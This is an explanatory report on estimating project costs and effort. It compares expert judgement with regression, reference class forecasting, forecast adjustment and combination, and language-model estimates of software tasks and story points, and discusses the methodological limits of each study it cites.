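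A firm can also record some local facts and include them in a model. The Montana bridge regression included whether the site was on a Native American reservation, and it put the extra cost there at about $680,000, which is large compared with the average of $1.07 million. That figure is very uncertain because the sample had only 38 bridges. New York's records name the client agency, so a model can account for one agency's projects usually running late, but not for the agency having just replaced the manager responsible. None of these datasets records whether a supplier is too busy to deliver on time, which an estimator can find out by telephone.

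Some industries have few similar past jobs on which to base an estimate. For *Expert judgement in cost estimating*, Rush and Roy (2001) worked with a European manufacturer of military aircraft whose past projects were spread over 50 years. Each generation of aircraft often used new technology, so nearest-neighbour tools had no good match and regression had to extrapolate far beyond the data. The estimators started from an older aircraft and adjusted its cost for new materials, manufacturing processes and expected savings. Rush and Roy checked their account of this reasoning with 11 experts from the aerospace, automotive and defence industries, with five to 32 years' experience.

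They conclude that judgement is unavoidable in such cases, but they did not measure how accurate it is. They also note that three experts given the same information will produce different estimates, and that the reasons behind a figure are often lost by the time anyone knows the actual cost. An aircraft can take 20 years to develop, so an estimator may retire before finding out how accurate the estimate was.

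### Reference class forecasting

A firm whose experts regularly underestimate costs can still use their estimates if it raises them to correct for the error. Reference class forecasting bases this correction on the recorded overruns of similar past projects, known as the reference class. Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic (2010), in *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches*, say the method is meant to offset two causes of overruns, optimism and deliberate misrepresentation. Britain made the method compulsory for major projects in 2003, according to Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*.

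The procedure, which Budzier, in *Challenges, Causes, Cures*, sets out for very large projects, has three steps:

1. Collect the estimates and final costs of similar past projects, and put their overruns in order of size.
2. Decide what risk of exceeding the new budget is acceptable.
3. Find the overrun that only that share of past projects exceeded, and add it to the expert's estimate. The addition is called an uplift.

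The New York data give a rough example, using time instead of money. Overruns made up about nine-tenths of the total error in the first schedules, so the errors can be treated roughly as overruns. Half of them were over 365 days and a quarter were over 833. If the first schedule for a new project is 2,000 days, a planner who accepts an even chance of finishing late should allow 2,365 days. One who accepts only a one-in-four chance should allow 2,833. For costs, the uplift is normally a percentage, so it grows with the budget.

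Under the last-step rule, the corrected figure counts as a model's estimate, with an expert's estimate as one of its inputs. The estimator still judges which projects will cost more than others, but the overall level comes from the records.

Even an unbiased estimate may need an uplift. According to *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, a British government report, traditional methods have estimated the median or most likely cost accurately, but projects that used them still had large overruns. This can happen because costs have a long upper tail, so a budget set at the most likely figure is too small even if the estimator judged that figure perfectly.

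Shrestha and colleagues tested a closely related correction in Tennessee. They adjusted the engineers' first estimates by a single factor based on the average growth of past estimates, and allowed for inflation. On 44 projects not used to calculate that growth, the average percentage error fell by about 38 points, measured against the engineers' final estimates rather than actual costs.

Nine of the 44 projects, six of them road widenings, account for nearly three-quarters of the 38-point average gain, while the error for the 17 bridge replacements fell by only 9 points. Several gains were over 100 points, which is impossible for underestimates under ordinary MAPE, so the researchers probably divided the errors by the estimate rather than the actual cost. That measure especially favours any method that raises low estimates. The test supports the correction, but 38 points probably overstates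 what a firm would gain.

An analyst can also vary the correction with the state of the market. *Predicting Ratio of Low Bid to Owner's Estimate Using Feedforward Neural Networks* describes a neural network that did this for highway projects in Georgia between 2010 and 2018, using data on bidding, construction, the economy and energy. The network significantly reduced the gap between the owner's estimate and the lowest bid. However, a project's final cost can still exceed the lowest bid.

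The usual objection to reference class forecasting is that choosing the class still requires judgement. Roads & Bridges' *lifting veil* gives average overruns from 258 transport projects: 20% for roads, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 45% for railways. A planned tramway that runs along a street and crosses a river shares features with all three. If its first estimate is $100 million, adding the average overrun would raise this to $120 million as a road, $134 million as a bridge or tunnel, or $145 million as a railway. A promoter who wants the project approved has a reason to class it as a road, because that gives the lowest figure. Park asks whether a method designed to correct honest mistakes can succeed in the public sector, where politics affects the figures.

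The choice between narrow and broad classes of project may matter less within one organisation. Shrestha and colleagues also tried a correction that averaged the past growth for a project's type of work, programme, county and region with the growth for all projects. It reduced the error by 37 points, almost the same as the single factor. Narrow classes contain fewer but more similar projects, and these two effects seem to have cancelled out in this test.

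If an estimator knows something unusual about a project, such as contaminated soil on the site, the estimate should probably be above the usual level for that class of project. But past overruns already include the cost of bad ground and similar surprises on other projects, so adding the full cost of the soil to the full uplift based on those overruns counts part of the risk twice.

An uplift also reflects how people estimated in the past. Tennessee's engineers now include the likely cost of a culvert, so their first estimates should grow less than they used to, and an uplift based on the old growth would raise them too far. The department would have to recalculate the uplift from newer projects, as Shrestha and colleagues advise.

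## Adjusting and combining forecasts in business

Reference class forecasting starts from an expert's estimate and corrects it with records. Many firms do the reverse when they forecast sales. Software calculates a figure from past sales, and managers change it if they have information the software lacks, such as a planned promotion. Under the last-step rule, the result is expert judgement because the managers' change comes last. A firm can also average separate forecasts from an expert and a model, which makes the last step a calculation. Jørgensen found only four studies that combined expert and model estimates of software effort. Most of the evidence on adjusting and combining forecasts therefore comes from sales, where a firm makes thousands of forecasts and soon learns how accurate each one was.

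### Raising and lowering sales forecasts

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) describes the companies as a nationwide retailer, an international food company, a subsidiary of an American drug company and a maker of cleaning products, all based in Britain. In each company, software forecast a product's sales from its past sales, and staff from departments such as marketing, production and sales met to review the forecasts. The food company changed 91% of its forecasts, while the retailer, which made over 26,000 a week, changed about 8%.

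At the three manufacturers, the changes lowered the average percentage error (MAPE) by 3.6 points. This small gain combines a large improvement with a large loss, as the figures in Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, a working paper on the same companies, make clear:

| Changes | Number | Average error before | Average error after | Median error before | Median error after |
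|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Fildes and Goodwin write that if the manufacturers had banned upward changes, the remaining changes would have lowered the error by over 20 points. That figure covers only the downward changes; averaged over all the forecasts that managers changed, the reduction would have been about 9 points. Upward changes also lowered the manufacturers' median error slightly, so a minority of very bad ones must have raised the average.

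MAPE exaggerates the contrast between upward and downward changes, because it penalises overestimates more heavily and so gives downward changes more error to remove. But managers also chose the wrong direction more often when they raised a forecast, a difference that does not depend on the error measure. At the manufacturers, 34% of upward changes and 28% of downward ones moved the forecast away from actual sales. At the retailer, 51% of upward changes and 21% of downward ones did.

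Fildes and Goodwin attribute the difference to optimism, encouraged by enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing. They found little evidence that managers had correctly foreseen the effect of a promotion but expected it too early. If managers had done this, one wrong change should rarely have followed another, but the manufacturers got the direction wrong 33% of the time after a wrong change, about the same as their usual rate of 32%.

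The retailer's upward adjustments look very inaccurate partly because its staff were often estimating how much stock to hold, not how much would sell. To avoid running out, they chose a level that demand would rarely exceed. If the software predicted 500 units, they might enter 550. Comparing that figure with actual sales is like comparing a budget that includes a reserve with the final cost. The retailer had never defined what its "forecasts" meant, so other managers could easily have mistaken them for the most likely level of demand.

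Optimism raises a sales forecast but lowers a cost estimate, so a firm should be most careful when an estimator wants to reduce the model's figure. The five Norwegian software projects that Jørgensen and Gruschke described fit this pattern, though they are too few to prove much. Estimators reduced the official figure on three of them, each time to fewer hours than the work took, but two of the reduced figures were still more accurate than the official ones.

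### Large changes and small ones

According to Fildes and colleagues, larger changes tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often reduced it. The working paper divides the changes in each direction at the median size. At the manufacturers, the larger half of the upward changes went in the right direction 74% of the time and the smaller half 55%, which is close to chance. For downward changes, the figures were 79% and 63%.

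Fildes and Goodwin think this is because senior managers will notice if a large change goes wrong, so forecasters make one only when they have reliable information about an important event. Small changes may be a compromise when the information is doubtful, or a way for staff to show that they are doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that people change more of the forecasts they see early in a meeting, and let later ones through once they feel they have done enough to justify the meeting.

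This explanation is plausible, but the researchers had to infer the quality of the information from the size of the change. In a survey of 149 forecasters, 69% said their companies recorded the reasons for changes, yet none of the four companies did so effectively. Managers could not explain their past changes from the notes they had kept. The firms therefore lacked the record Meehl wanted of how often someone had been right when they claimed that a case was different.

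Banning small changes would not necessarily have made forecasts more accurate. When Fildes and colleagues tested such a ban on later forecasts that they had set aside, cancelling the smaller half of the changes raised the manufacturers' average error from 42.5% to 45.1% for upward changes and from 29.8% to 36.0% for downward ones. This result is hard to reconcile with the finding that small changes often do harm. The safer conclusion is that small changes take up time and gain little.

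Some of the managers' success came from correcting poor models. The companies' software used methods far from best practice, and nobody had tuned it properly. At the retailer, repeating the previous week's sales was more accurate on average than the software, with or without the managers' changes. As in the software experiments with uncalibrated formulas, a person can improve on a bad model without any special knowledge. But when the manufacturers' managers lowered forecasts, their average error was 26.6%, compared with 41.4% for repeating the previous month's sales, so they evidently knew something useful about the coming month.

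A promotion missing from the software's data is much like the broken-leg case. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that tested whether overruling a formula for such facts improves accuracy, but the large changes come close to being such a test. *Man vs. Model* (1990), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, offers related evidence from economics. It compared forecasters' adjusted figures with the same models' mechanical forecasts. The adjustments improved accuracy more often than not, with significant exceptions.

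According to the working paper's review of laboratory experiments, people often change a statistical forecast even when they have no extra information, apparently because they see patterns in random variation. In a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor, people kept doing so even though a display showed that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. When people knew about an event that the model left out, their changes usually helped, provided the information was reliable and random variation did not hide the event's effect. Many participants in these experiments were students, so a company's forecasters might do better.

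### Half model, half manager

Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, combined managers' forecasts with those of simple models in five business forecasting situations. In all five, the combination was more accurate than either the model or the manager alone. On average, it explained 9 percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two, a 16% gain that implies a rise from about 56% to about 65%. They also assessed a simple rule that weights the two forecasts equally, "50% model + 50% manager".

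A manager who only repeats the model's reasoning adds nothing to it, so Blattberg and Hoch presented a method for isolating the manager's intuition. The usual way is to calculate how far each of the manager's forecasts departs from what one would expect from the model's data, then check whether the departures are related to the outcomes. The C in Goldberg's equation measures this relationship.

For example, suppose a model estimates 300 hours for each of four jobs:

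| Model | Estimator | Actual | Average of model and estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 260 | 280 | 280 |
| 300 | 280 | 290 | 290 |
| 300 | 320 | 310 | 310 |
| 300 | 340 | 320 | 320 |

In this example, the estimator's figures differ from the model's in the right direction but by twice as much as they should, so averaging the two gives the actual hours on every job. The firm should use the model alone if these differences are unrelated to the actual hours, and the estimator alone if the estimator is exactly right. Equal weights are therefore a reasonable choice when a firm doesn't know how well its estimator improves on the model, but it can measure this from past jobs.

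Fildes and colleagues tried equal weights on the forecasts that they had set aside. The managers had already seen the software's figure, so averaging simply cut each of their changes in half. The researchers also fitted separate weights for each company and for upward and downward changes. These are the average errors:

| Changes | Software alone | Managers' changes | Half and half | Fitted weights |
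|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 32.3% | 42.5% | 38.1% | 32.9% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 52.6% | 29.8% | 49.3% | 28.6% |
| Retailer, upward | 30.3% | 47.7% | 38.5% | 27.4% |
| Retailer, downward | 35.2% | 23.6% | 27.8% | 18.9% |

Halving the changes helped where managers had raised forecasts too far, but not enough to match the software alone. It made the downward changes worse, because many of those were too small already. (The manufacturers' half-and-half figures cannot be quite right if every column covers the same forecasts. An average of two forecasts cannot have a larger average error than the mean of their errors, which is 41.2% for the downward changes.)

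The fitted weights did best overall. With them, the manager's change becomes one more input to a calculation, much as an expert's estimate does in reference class forecasting. However, the researchers fitted them to thousands of past changes, and a firm that estimates 20 jobs a year could fit only very rough weights. Fildes and colleagues also warn that managers who know about the correction may put in less effort, or exaggerate their figures to cancel it out.

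### Comparing jobs that look the same to the model

A firm may first want to know whether its estimator adds any information. Alur and colleagues proposed a test for this in *Auditing for human expertise* (2023) and developed the idea in *Human expertise in algorithmic prediction* (2024). Shah, Mandal and Azhar describe the test in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) as checking whether an expert's predictions are still related to the outcomes among cases with the same recorded features. A model has to treat such cases alike. An expert who can tell which of them will turn out differently must be using information that is missing from the records.

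A firm could test whether an estimator knows anything useful beyond a job's size, type of work and customer by finding pairs of past jobs that are nearly the same in all three. If the estimator knew nothing more, the job with the higher estimate would cost more in about half of the pairs. The probability of getting at least nine of ten pairs right by luck is about 1%. The test needs no model and works even if the estimator is always too low, because it only checks whether the job with the higher estimate also cost more.

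Cost records can mislead in two ways. Teams may adjust their work to match the estimate, and a firm that bids for work learns the cost only of the jobs it wins, which tend to be those it estimated low. Shah and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Kleinberg and others on this second problem, which arises whenever a person's judgement determines which outcomes can be observed. In-house jobs avoid this problem because the firm does them whatever the estimate.

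### When an average beats the better estimate

An estimator can improve a combined estimate even if they are less accurate than the model, because two errors in opposite directions partly cancel. How much they cancel depends on how closely the errors are related. If the two errors have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of r, and neither estimate is biased, the variance of the simple average's error is

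(s₁² + s₂² + 2 × r × s₁ × s₂) ÷ 4

Suppose the model's errors have a spread of 20 hours and the estimator's a spread of 25. These are the results for the average:

| Correlation between the errors | Spread of the average's error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0 |
| 0.2 | 17.5 |
| 0.575 | 20.0 |
| 0.9 | 21.9 |

When the estimator's and the model's errors have a correlation of 0.2, the average of the two estimates is more accurate than either one. At 0.9 it is less accurate than the model alone, because the two make nearly the same errors and the estimator's are larger. The average is more accurate than the model only when the correlation is below 0.575. That limit falls as the estimator's errors grow relative to the model's. If the estimator's errors had a spread of 35 hours, the average would not be more accurate than the model even if their errors were uncorrelated.

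The best possible weights would improve little on the simple average in the first case. At a correlation of 0.2, the best weight for the model is about 64%, which lowers the spread from 17.5 to 17.1. A firm with few records would probably lose more accuracy by misjudging the weights than it could gain from them.

Ihsine and Ihsine (2026), in *Governed Human–AI Prioritization Under Uncertainty*, ran a larger version of this calculation. They simulated an expert, an analogy method, a formula and an AI system, and combined their estimates, giving more weight to those that had been more accurate on 2,500 earlier tasks. When the errors were unrelated, the combined estimate's average error was 42.2% lower than that of the best single estimator. The gain shrank to 4.4% when the errors had a correlation of 0.6, and at 0.8 the best single estimator was more accurate than the combination. They chose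 the correlations themselves, so the simulation cannot show how closely real estimators' errors are related.

MacDonell and Shepperd (2003), in *Combining techniques to optimize effort predictions in software project management*, looked at this with real estimates for a medical records system. They fitted a regression and a nearest-neighbour model to 51 tasks, tested them on 26 others, and then repeated this with a different split. The project managers' own estimates supplied the expert judgement. Jørgensen gives the total errors in hours:

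| Method | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 296 | 410 |
| Nearest neighbours | 254 | 360 |
| Regression | 241 | 223 |
| Average of all three | 214 | 226 |

In the first set, the average was more accurate than any single method. In the second, it was about as accurate as the regression, even though two-thirds of its weight was on methods with much larger errors. This was possible because the methods tended to fail on different tasks. MacDonell and Shepperd found that the methods' accuracy was barely or even negatively correlated, so when one did badly, at least one of the others usually did much better.

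Choosing the right method for each task would have been even better than averaging, which avoids the need to choose. MacDonell and Shepperd tried several techniques, including a program that searches the data for if-then rules, but found no simple way to make that choice in advance. However, the figures do not include an average of the two models without the experts, so the experts' contribution is unclear. The experts had the largest errors in both sets, and a firm might have done equally well without them.

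The other three software studies of combined estimates had mixed results. Practitioners in the 1999 experiment estimated more accurately after seeing a model's output, but averaging several methods did not improve accuracy at the outsourcing company that Kitchenham and colleagues studied. In the 1990 experiment by Kusters and colleagues, the project leaders also combined their own estimates with those of the two tools, and the results averaged 27.7 person-months for a project that had taken eight. The leaders' own estimates and those of both tools were all far too high, so combining them could not cancel out the errors.

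An estimator who sees the model's figure first is likely to make errors more like the model's. Fildes and colleagues found that managers generally gave the software's forecast too much weight. A firm that plans to average the two figures should therefore ask for the estimator's before showing them the model's. It could let the estimator explain a large difference afterwards, since either figure may have left something out.

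### When extra knowledge changes a bid

Even an estimator who passes Alur and colleagues' test may not be worth consulting on every job. Shah and colleagues argue that extra knowledge has value only if it changes what somebody does. They measure that value in three steps:

1. Find the action that is best according to the model alone.
2. Find the action that is best once the expert has added what they know.
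3. Calculate how much it would cost to stick with the first action anyway.

They call this loss "boundary regret". It is zero whenever the two actions are the same, however much the expert has improved the prediction. Its average over all the expert's possible reports equals the value of consulting the expert. Shah and colleagues proved this with the proof checker Lean for any decision with a fixed, finite set of actions.

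In an invented example of a bid decision, a customer offers a firm a fixed price of $100,000 for a job that will cost $80,000 if the ground is sound and $130,000 if it is not. The model estimates a 20% chance of bad ground, so accepting has an expected profit of $10,000. The firm should accept as long as that chance is below 40%. It can send its estimator to inspect the site first, and one site in four shows a worrying sign.

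| Price | Chance of bad ground after a worrying sign | Chance after no such sign | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 35% | 15% | $0 |
| $100,000 | 65% | 5% | $3,125 |
| $95,000 | 35% | 15% | $625 |

In the first row, the estimator learns something about the ground, but the firm accepts the job whatever they find. In the second, accepting after a worrying sign would lose $12,500 on average, so the firm declines. This happens at one site in four, so the visit is worth a quarter of that amount, or $3,125. In the last row, the estimator knows as much as in the first, but the lower price reduces the highest acceptable chance of bad ground to 30%, so the same knowledge now changes the decision.

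This reasoning applies to a firm that can only accept or decline. If the firm sets its own price, almost any change in the estimate can change the bid, so even modest knowledge may be worth having.

Shah and colleagues tested their argument on chest X-rays, using an image classifier and five radiologists who each judged five conditions. When false alarms and missed conditions were equally bad, the radiologists' information tended to be most valuable for decisions on the cases where it most improved the prediction, with an average correlation of 0.48. When a false alarm was five times as bad as a missed condition, the correlation disappeared, even though the radiologists knew just as much. For 18 of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition, the extra information then never changed the best decision. The researchers took the majority view of the other four radiologists as the correct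 answer, which may overstate how much a radiologist adds.

The same data suggest which jobs an estimator with little time should review. With equal penalties and time to review a tenth of the images, choosing them by predicted boundary regret raised the share of correct decisions by 8.8 percentage points. Choosing those where the model was closest to changing its decision raised it by 7.4 points, and choosing at random raised it by 3.9. A contractor could use the second method, which is simpler than the first, by sending its estimator the jobs whose modelled cost is close to the price on offer.

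### People and AI systems together

In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a systematic review and meta-analysis of experiments that combined people with AI systems. According to Shah and colleagues, it found that the combinations often did no better than the more accurate of the two alone. In the averaging example, the average does not meet this demanding standard once the correlation between the errors exceeds 0.575, although a firm that did not know which estimate was better might still prefer the average.

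Peng, Garg and Kleinberg showed in 2025 that a fixed rule for combining forecasts into a yes-or-no prediction can be less accurate than every individual forecaster, even if each forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Shah and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Schoeffer and others in which explanations changed how much people relied on an AI system but did not necessarily help them recognise when it was right.

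In *AgentDS Technical Report*, Luo, Du and colleagues (2026) are more positive about combining the two. They ran a ten-day contest with 17 prediction problems from six industries, including quality costs and delays in manufacturing. The data were artificial, and the researchers hid some of the important facts in images, text and other files. The 29 teams could use any AI tools. The researchers then ran eight AI systems without human help, which would have ranked between 9th and 14th. They conclude that people working with AI outperform either alone.

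The contest supports only part of that conclusion, because it had no group of people working without AI. The comparison with AI alone was also uneven, because the teams had ten days and up to 100 attempts at each problem. The AI systems that could revise their work had ten minutes per problem, and the others had to write a complete solution in a single attempt. The organisers had also designed the problems so that standard methods would do poorly without knowledge of the industry.

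Even so, the contest shows a different way to use an expert. The contestants decided which facts mattered, worked out how to extract them from the files, and built them into a program that made all the predictions, rather than adjusting a model's predictions one at a time. Several teams began with AI systems that worked on their own and later switched to guiding the AI themselves. A firm could similarly have its estimator build facts that recur from job to job into a model, and adjust individual forecasts only for facts that do not recur.

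## Language models that read the job description

Many of the facts missing from earlier cost models were written down in a specification, an email or a drawing. A regression can't use them until somebody turns them into numbers, but a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can read the documents directly. If the estimator's advantage comes mostly from such documents, as Jørgensen's emphasis on missing context might suggest, a model that reads them should remove much of that advantage.

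### From a description to a number

The simplest method is to give the model a description of the task and ask how many hours it will take. Most researchers also include some past tasks with known effort, to show how long such work takes or what scale a team uses. *BRIDGE* (2026), for example, prompts Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 with the full description and reference points across the expected range of difficulty, and asks for a single figure in minutes.

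The past tasks can be the same for every estimate, or a program can retrieve the most similar ones each time:

1. Convert every task description into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.
2. Do the same for the new task and find the past tasks whose lists are closest to it.
3. Give the language model those tasks, their recorded effort and the new description.
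4. Take the number it returns as the estimate.

This is nearest-neighbour estimation with text in place of recorded features and the language model in place of the final averaging. Under the last-step rule, the result counts as a model's estimate. However, it is less consistent than a regression, because the wording of the question affects the answer. When researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, asked Claude in different words how long 1,800 pieces of work would take a person, its answers to the different wordings had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 on a log scale.

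### Tests against recorded hours

The most useful recent comparison comes from the same researchers. Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, took 1,000 tasks from the public records of open-source software projects. Each task had a developer's estimate and the hours actually logged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only the title and description, and had to answer with a number and no explanation. The developers knew the code and had seen how long similar tasks took. These are the correlations with the logged hours:

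| | By rank | On a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude, description only | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude, with ten past tasks | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Tamkin and McCrory describe Claude's estimates as only slightly worse than the developers'. That is fair for how the estimates rank tasks, but on the log scale the developers' estimates explained about 45% of the variation in hours and Claude's explained 21%. A firm that used Claude instead of developers would therefore lose little accuracy if it only wanted to order tasks by size, but more if it needed the number of hours.

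Claude also tended to overestimate, especially on short tasks, but to underestimate long ones. A firm could partly correct this using its own records. Correlations don't show whose estimates were closer in hours, and Tamkin and McCrory don't report average errors.

Since the developers had more information, the test can't show whether their advantage came from better judgement or from knowing more. The ten examples hardly helped, which suggests that Claude's main problem was not a poor sense of how long software work takes in general. The developers may also have adjusted their work, or the hours they logged, to match their estimates. Newer models may narrow the gap, since Sonnet 4.5 did better than Sonnet 4.

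An older test also favoured the experts. Alhamed and Storer (2022), in *Evaluation of Context-Aware Language Models and Experts for Effort Estimation*, used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to sort tasks into seven bands, from one hour to more than two weeks. They trained it separately on each project's tasks. On a score where 1 is perfect, the experts averaged 0.70 across nine open-source projects. They did better than the best text model, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The model averaged 0.68 across a wider set of 35 projects.

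The experts were still inaccurate, with an average percentage error of 280%, although many of the tasks took an hour or less, so a small overestimate could be a very large percentage. Alhamed and Storer had also removed outliers before the test, so the results provide little evidence about unusual jobs, where an expert might have the largest advantage. Methods that only counted words did about as well as BERT, perhaps because the descriptions contained little information about effort for a more capable model to use.

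Tests of this kind are hard to find outside software. *CEQuest* (2025) tests language models on interpreting construction drawings and answering estimation questions, and notes a lack of public datasets for this work. A model that reads drawings could identify the retaining wall that Tennessee's road cost model had no input for. But to show that it estimates better than an engineer, researchers would need estimates from both for the same projects, along with the final costs.

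### Predicting story points

In most studies of language models for effort estimation, the models predict story points instead of hours. Story points are a team's relative rating of the effort a task needs. They have no unit, and one team may give 8 points to a task that another team would give 3. Teams often agree on them through Planning Poker, in which each member chooses a numbered card, everyone reveals their cards at once, and the group discusses any differences.

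Shetty, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Agile Story Point Estimation with Large Language Models*, tested four models from 2025 on 16 software projects. They compared them with a text model that other researchers had trained on 80% of each project's rated tasks. These are the average correlations with the developers' ratings:

| Model | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
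| Kimi K2 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Text model trained on the project | 0.32 | |

In some projects, two of the models did better with no examples than the trained model did with hundreds, so they could help a new team that has no records. The five examples in the table covered the project's whole range of ratings, which worked better for DeepSeek and Kimi than showing tasks with the five most common ratings. But even a correlation of 0.45 explains only about a fifth of the variation in the ratings.

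The language models were less accurate when asked which of two tasks was larger than when they rated each task separately, although people usually find the comparison easier. When Shetty and colleagues asked DeepSeek to compare two tasks directly, it was right 63% of the time, compared with 74% when they derived the answer from its separate ratings.

Retrieving similar tasks has not yet brought a clear gain. In *Agile Story-Point Estimation*, Maha, Rahman and Roy (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from 2024, the two to four most similar past tasks from the same project. Averaged over 23 open-source projects, the model's error was 1.83 story points with the better of two embedding methods, compared with 1.81 for Deep-SE, an older neural network trained on each project. Retrieval was not significantly better than any of the four older methods they tested, even though they appear to have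 chosen the retrieval settings using results on the test tasks.

One of their examples suggests why. The new task was to update a software component named spring-data-hadoop. The program found three earlier updates of the same component, but the team had rated them 8, 3 and 1. The similarity of the text apparently didn't capture what made one update so much harder than another. A larger model might have found more clues in the descriptions, or the reason may never have been written down.

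### Learning a team's scale

Bui, Dam and Hoda (2025), in *An LLM-based multi-agent framework for agile effort estimation*, built a system in which several AI agents play Planning Poker with human developers. Each agent has a role, such as front-end developer, and can ask questions, defend its estimate and change it after discussion. For the accuracy test, however, they used a single agent without any discussion. It ran on Llama-3.1-8B, another small model from 2024, either unchanged or after further training on the project's own rated tasks. The table shows its average errors in story points, along with those of Deep-SE and Fine-SE, a 2024 model:

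| Project | Rated tasks | Llama unchanged | Llama trained further | Deep-SE | Fine-SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Management | 4,320 | 17.1 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Mesos | 414 | 7.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Talend Data Quality | 73 | 7.1 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Usergrid | 100 | 11.3 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 1.8 |

Without further training, Llama was off by 11.3 points on Usergrid, where no task had a rating above 8, so its estimates were evidently not on the team's scale. This problem would not show up in Shetty and colleagues' correlations. The further training is a form of calibration, and it mattered much more here than which trained model was used.

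The very low error on Usergrid is less impressive than it looks, because the test seems to have covered only about 20 tasks and most of the project's ratings were close to 3. Answering 3 every time would also have done fairly well. Bui and colleagues also compared their agent with GPT2SP, a 2022 model, and found no statistically significant difference on Data Management, the largest project. According to Maha and colleagues, a later replication found a bug in the original GPT2SP study that made its published results unreliable.

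*Fine-SE* gives a text model some of what an estimator knows by combining the text of a task with what its makers call expert features, which describe the task from a different perspective. When Bui and colleagues reran it on the four public projects, it had a lower average error than Deep-SE, which uses text alone, on only one project. It had a lower percentage error on three, but that measure favours low estimates. The two models also process text differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the expert features. Fine-SE's makers had also tested it on 17 industrial projects, where expert features might be more informative, but the rerun did not include those projects.

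Twelve practitioners also tried the full multi-agent system, this time running on GPT-4o mini, to estimate the work for a simplified online shop. Eight agreed that the agents helped the group reach consensus efficiently, and four thought an agent could replace an expert. Nobody built the shop, so the study can't show whether the agreed estimates were accurate.

### When the target is an expert's rating

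A test that scores a model against story points measures how closely its estimates match the developers'. It cannot show that the model estimates cost better than they do, because their ratings count as the right answers. Suppose a team rates one task 3 and another 8, but the first takes 20 hours and the second 15. The test would score a model that repeated the team's mistake above one that correctly predicted the first task would take longer.

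Maha and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may contain human biases, such as the influence of senior or dominant team members. They would have preferred to use only tasks whose estimates had proved accurate, but could not identify them.

A model that agrees with developers may also predict cost poorly. Suppose the correlation between ratings and actual hours is about 0.67, as it was for the developers' estimates in Tamkin and McCrory's test. A model that correlates at 0.45 with the ratings, and has no other information about cost, would correlate at only about 0.30 with the hours. That correlation could be higher if the model used relevant information that the team had missed, but the resulting differences from the team's ratings would count as errors in a story-point test.

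A model that imitates a team's ratings may still save hours of meetings. It could also be more accurate than the team, as Goldberg's formulas were more accurate than most of the psychologists they imitated. Goldberg could show this only because he also had the patients' diagnoses.

### Answers the model may have seen

Language models are trained on large amounts of public text, which may include the tasks that researchers later use to test them. Open-source projects often publish their task records online, with the story points or logged hours next to the description. Shetty and colleagues used tasks from 2016 or earlier to test models released in 2025. A model might therefore partly reproduce a rating from its training data instead of estimating it from the description.

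Correlations below 0.5 make it unlikely that the models had memorised the answers wholesale, but even partial memorisation could explain some of their lead over the trained model. Shetty and colleagues do not list this among the threats to their results. Tamkin and McCrory mention no check for it either. If Claude had seen some of the logged hours, the developers' real advantage would be larger than the table shows. Maha and colleagues retrieved only earlier tasks, which keeps later ones out of the prompt, but Llama may still have seen them in training.

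A firm can avoid the problem by testing a model on its own unpublished jobs, or on jobs completed after the model's training ended.

### Facts that no document contains

Language models' estimates are closer to people's when the models are given more than a short description. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, gave GPT-5 summaries of completed staff sessions with an AI coding tool, along with the code changes. GPT-5 estimated how long the work would have taken without AI. Its estimates had a log-scale correlation of 0.83 with 34 estimates by staff, and were typically within a factor of two to three of them.

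*Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026), from Cognition, which sells such a tool, reports a correlation of 0.74 between the model's estimates and people's estimates on 233 sessions. The number of changed lines of code explained only 27% of the variation in people's estimates, about half as much as the full record did. In both studies the target was again a human estimate. The model was also given the finished work, which nobody has when preparing a quote.

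Cognition's first version gave estimates about half as large as people's, so the company corrected them with a formula fitted on a log scale. The human estimates still added up to 1.4 times the corrected total, which is to be expected because fitting on a log scale tends to make totals too low.

A job description is the same whoever does the work, and even a full record of the work may not show who would do it or how quickly. In Cognition's data, about half of the remaining disagreement was between users, who differed both in how they estimated and in how fast they worked. METR notes that its staff specialise, so they finish their usual tasks faster than a typical experienced engineer would. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes a software issue that the code's maintainers could resolve much faster than outsiders.

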